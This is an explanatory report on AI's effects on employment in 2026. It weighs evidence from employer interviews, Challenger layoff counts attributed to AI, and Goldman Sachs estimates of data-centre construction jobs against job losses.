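Evidence from other countries is also divided. In a 2025 study of Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no measurable effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Another 2025 study, by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, found that British firms with more exposed workforces had reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. The Danish study is especially careful because it had data on who actually used the tools, but it measures the effect of early chatbots.

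### Companies that grow without hiring

The payroll records show that employers are hiring fewer young people, but not why. For *Working with AI*, Anthropic asked some employers about their thinking. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal 2026) lists start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers among them. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the proportions below don't apply to American business in general. The companies may also want to sound like successful customers because they were talking to their own supplier.

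Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

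One company introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent. This counts against the idea that AI will raise demand for human checkers, since the agent took over the checking. Another company decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves. Neely observes that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing such queries and defending them.

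Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that nine companies had also cut back on outsourced software development, customer service or legal work. A company that ends a contract with a call centre in Manila lays off none of its own staff, and any jobs lost there don't appear in American statistics. If the contractor is a law firm in Ohio, any jobs lost do appear, but the firm will probably attribute them to losing a client. Studies that look for AI's effects inside the firms that adopt it will miss both kinds of loss.

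Huxiu also reports that 55 per cent of the uses of AI with a clear benefit increased a company's output and 19 per cent reduced its costs. The higher output is encouraging because firms that produce more may eventually need more people. But two thirds of the companies were hiring less, so most seem to have been able to produce more with their existing staff.

Interviews like these come closer than most data to comparing employment with and without AI, because executives described how many people they would have hired without it. But their answers can overstate job losses if a company might not have existed without AI. One start-up said it would have needed four times as many staff, which would be 40 people if it employs 10. A start-up that had to pay 40 people might never have found investors, in which case AI created 10 jobs rather than prevented 30. The answer is stronger evidence of lost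 jobs when it comes from an established insurer that would certainly have hired the extra staff.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoffs get more attention than unfilled vacancies, partly because Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the latest figures for cuts attributed to AI.

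| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The 142,393 cuts are 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, when employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. The monthly figures vary widely because a few large announcements can dominate them. The November figure, which Challenger published on 3 December, was more than 16 times higher than October's, but Lichtenberg wrote the next day, based on October's figure, that the count had gone flat.

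The reasons for November's rise in layoffs may matter more than its size. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said that month that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. The count includes such a plan years before most of the workers leave, and some of them may leave by retiring.

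Total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent over the same period, but more than half of the fall came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025 and dropped by 92 per cent. The overall fall is therefore weak evidence that AI's effect is trivial or that the economy is absorbing it. Blumenfeld reports that technology companies announced 16 per cent more cuts than the year before and that insurers' cuts more than doubled. Employers' hiring plans rose by 36 per cent, which is a better sign for employment than the fall in cuts, although the plans cover hiring for every reason.

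Even the highest monthly figure is small compared with normal turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, most of them without an announcement, so the AI figures are too small to show a net loss of jobs across the economy.

Some of the job cuts attributed to AI happen because companies need money for AI, not because it has displaced workers. Andy Challenger told CBS in April that the money for the jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. A company may dismiss 50 people to pay for computing power even though AI does none of their work. AI is still a cause of the loss, but the money then employs somebody else, perhaps an electrician at a data centre.

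### Jobs that AI has created

Data centres provide the most direct evidence of jobs created by AI. Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the overall construction trend. Lichtenberg reports that in the same note they counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026.

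The difference between the two figures, 111,000, does not measure net jobs created by AI. As Lichtenberg notes, the layoff figure includes only announced cuts that a company blamed on AI and leaves out reduced hiring, while the construction figure is a difference from a trend, not a count of people. Goldman's other estimate is a better comparison because it is meant to measure a net effect. As of June 2026, the loss in the bank's model was about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

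| Estimate | Size | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction connected with data centres, above trend | +319,000 | Since 2022 | Jobs that the boom draws away from other building work |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | −208,000 | May 2023 to October 2026 | Reduced hiring and unannounced cuts |
| Goldman's net loss in affected industries | −11,000 a month | As of June 2026 | Jobs in other industries |
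| Finance chiefs' expected net loss | −502,000 | 2026 | Firms that have yet to open |

A steady loss of 11,000 jobs a month would total 132,000 a year, about a quarter of the loss the finance chiefs expected for 2026. A monthly loss of that size is noticeable but not dramatic in an economy that was adding 67,000 jobs a month.

Goldman's figures suggest that the building boom may recently have outweighed that loss. The bank estimated 212,000 additional construction jobs at the beginning of June and 319,000 six months later, a rise of nearly 18,000 a month. If the loss elsewhere stayed at 11,000 a month, AI was adding about 7,000 jobs a month on balance. Of the evidence on actual employment, this comes closest to supporting the conclusion that AI is creating jobs on balance, and it deserves more attention than the Forum's figure of 170 million.

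The calculation is unreliable, though, because some of the workers on data-centre sites would otherwise have been building houses or offices. Suppose data centres hire 100 electricians, 60 of whom leave other building projects that don't replace them. Construction has gained 40 jobs, but a comparison with the rest of the industry exaggerates the boom because it sets a rise of 100 at data centres against a fall of 60 elsewhere. Young people who move between occupations create the same problem, except that here the error makes AI's effect on employment look better than it is. In November, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported little or no change in construction as a whole. One month is weak evidence, but a shift of workers within the industry would produce this pattern.

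The work is also temporary. Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one, so these jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new data centres. In the American national accounts, investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, according to Goldman, a difference equal to 2.1 per cent of the economy. If that investment merely stopped growing, construction could stop adding jobs while offices went on hiring fewer people.

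Manufacturing has also gained 117,000 jobs since December 2025. Makers of metal products, computers and electronics together added 6,500 in November. It is uncertain how much of this growth is due to AI, because tariffs, defence orders and ordinary recovery also affect factories.

Goldman's construction figure doesn't include jobs at AI developers, specialist posts at other companies or the staff of new businesses that AI made possible. These are gains too, but they are harder to count. A bank that renames a data analyst's job "AI engineer" hasn't added a job, and new businesses may take work from older ones. The jobs created when people spend the money AI saves them are even harder to trace.
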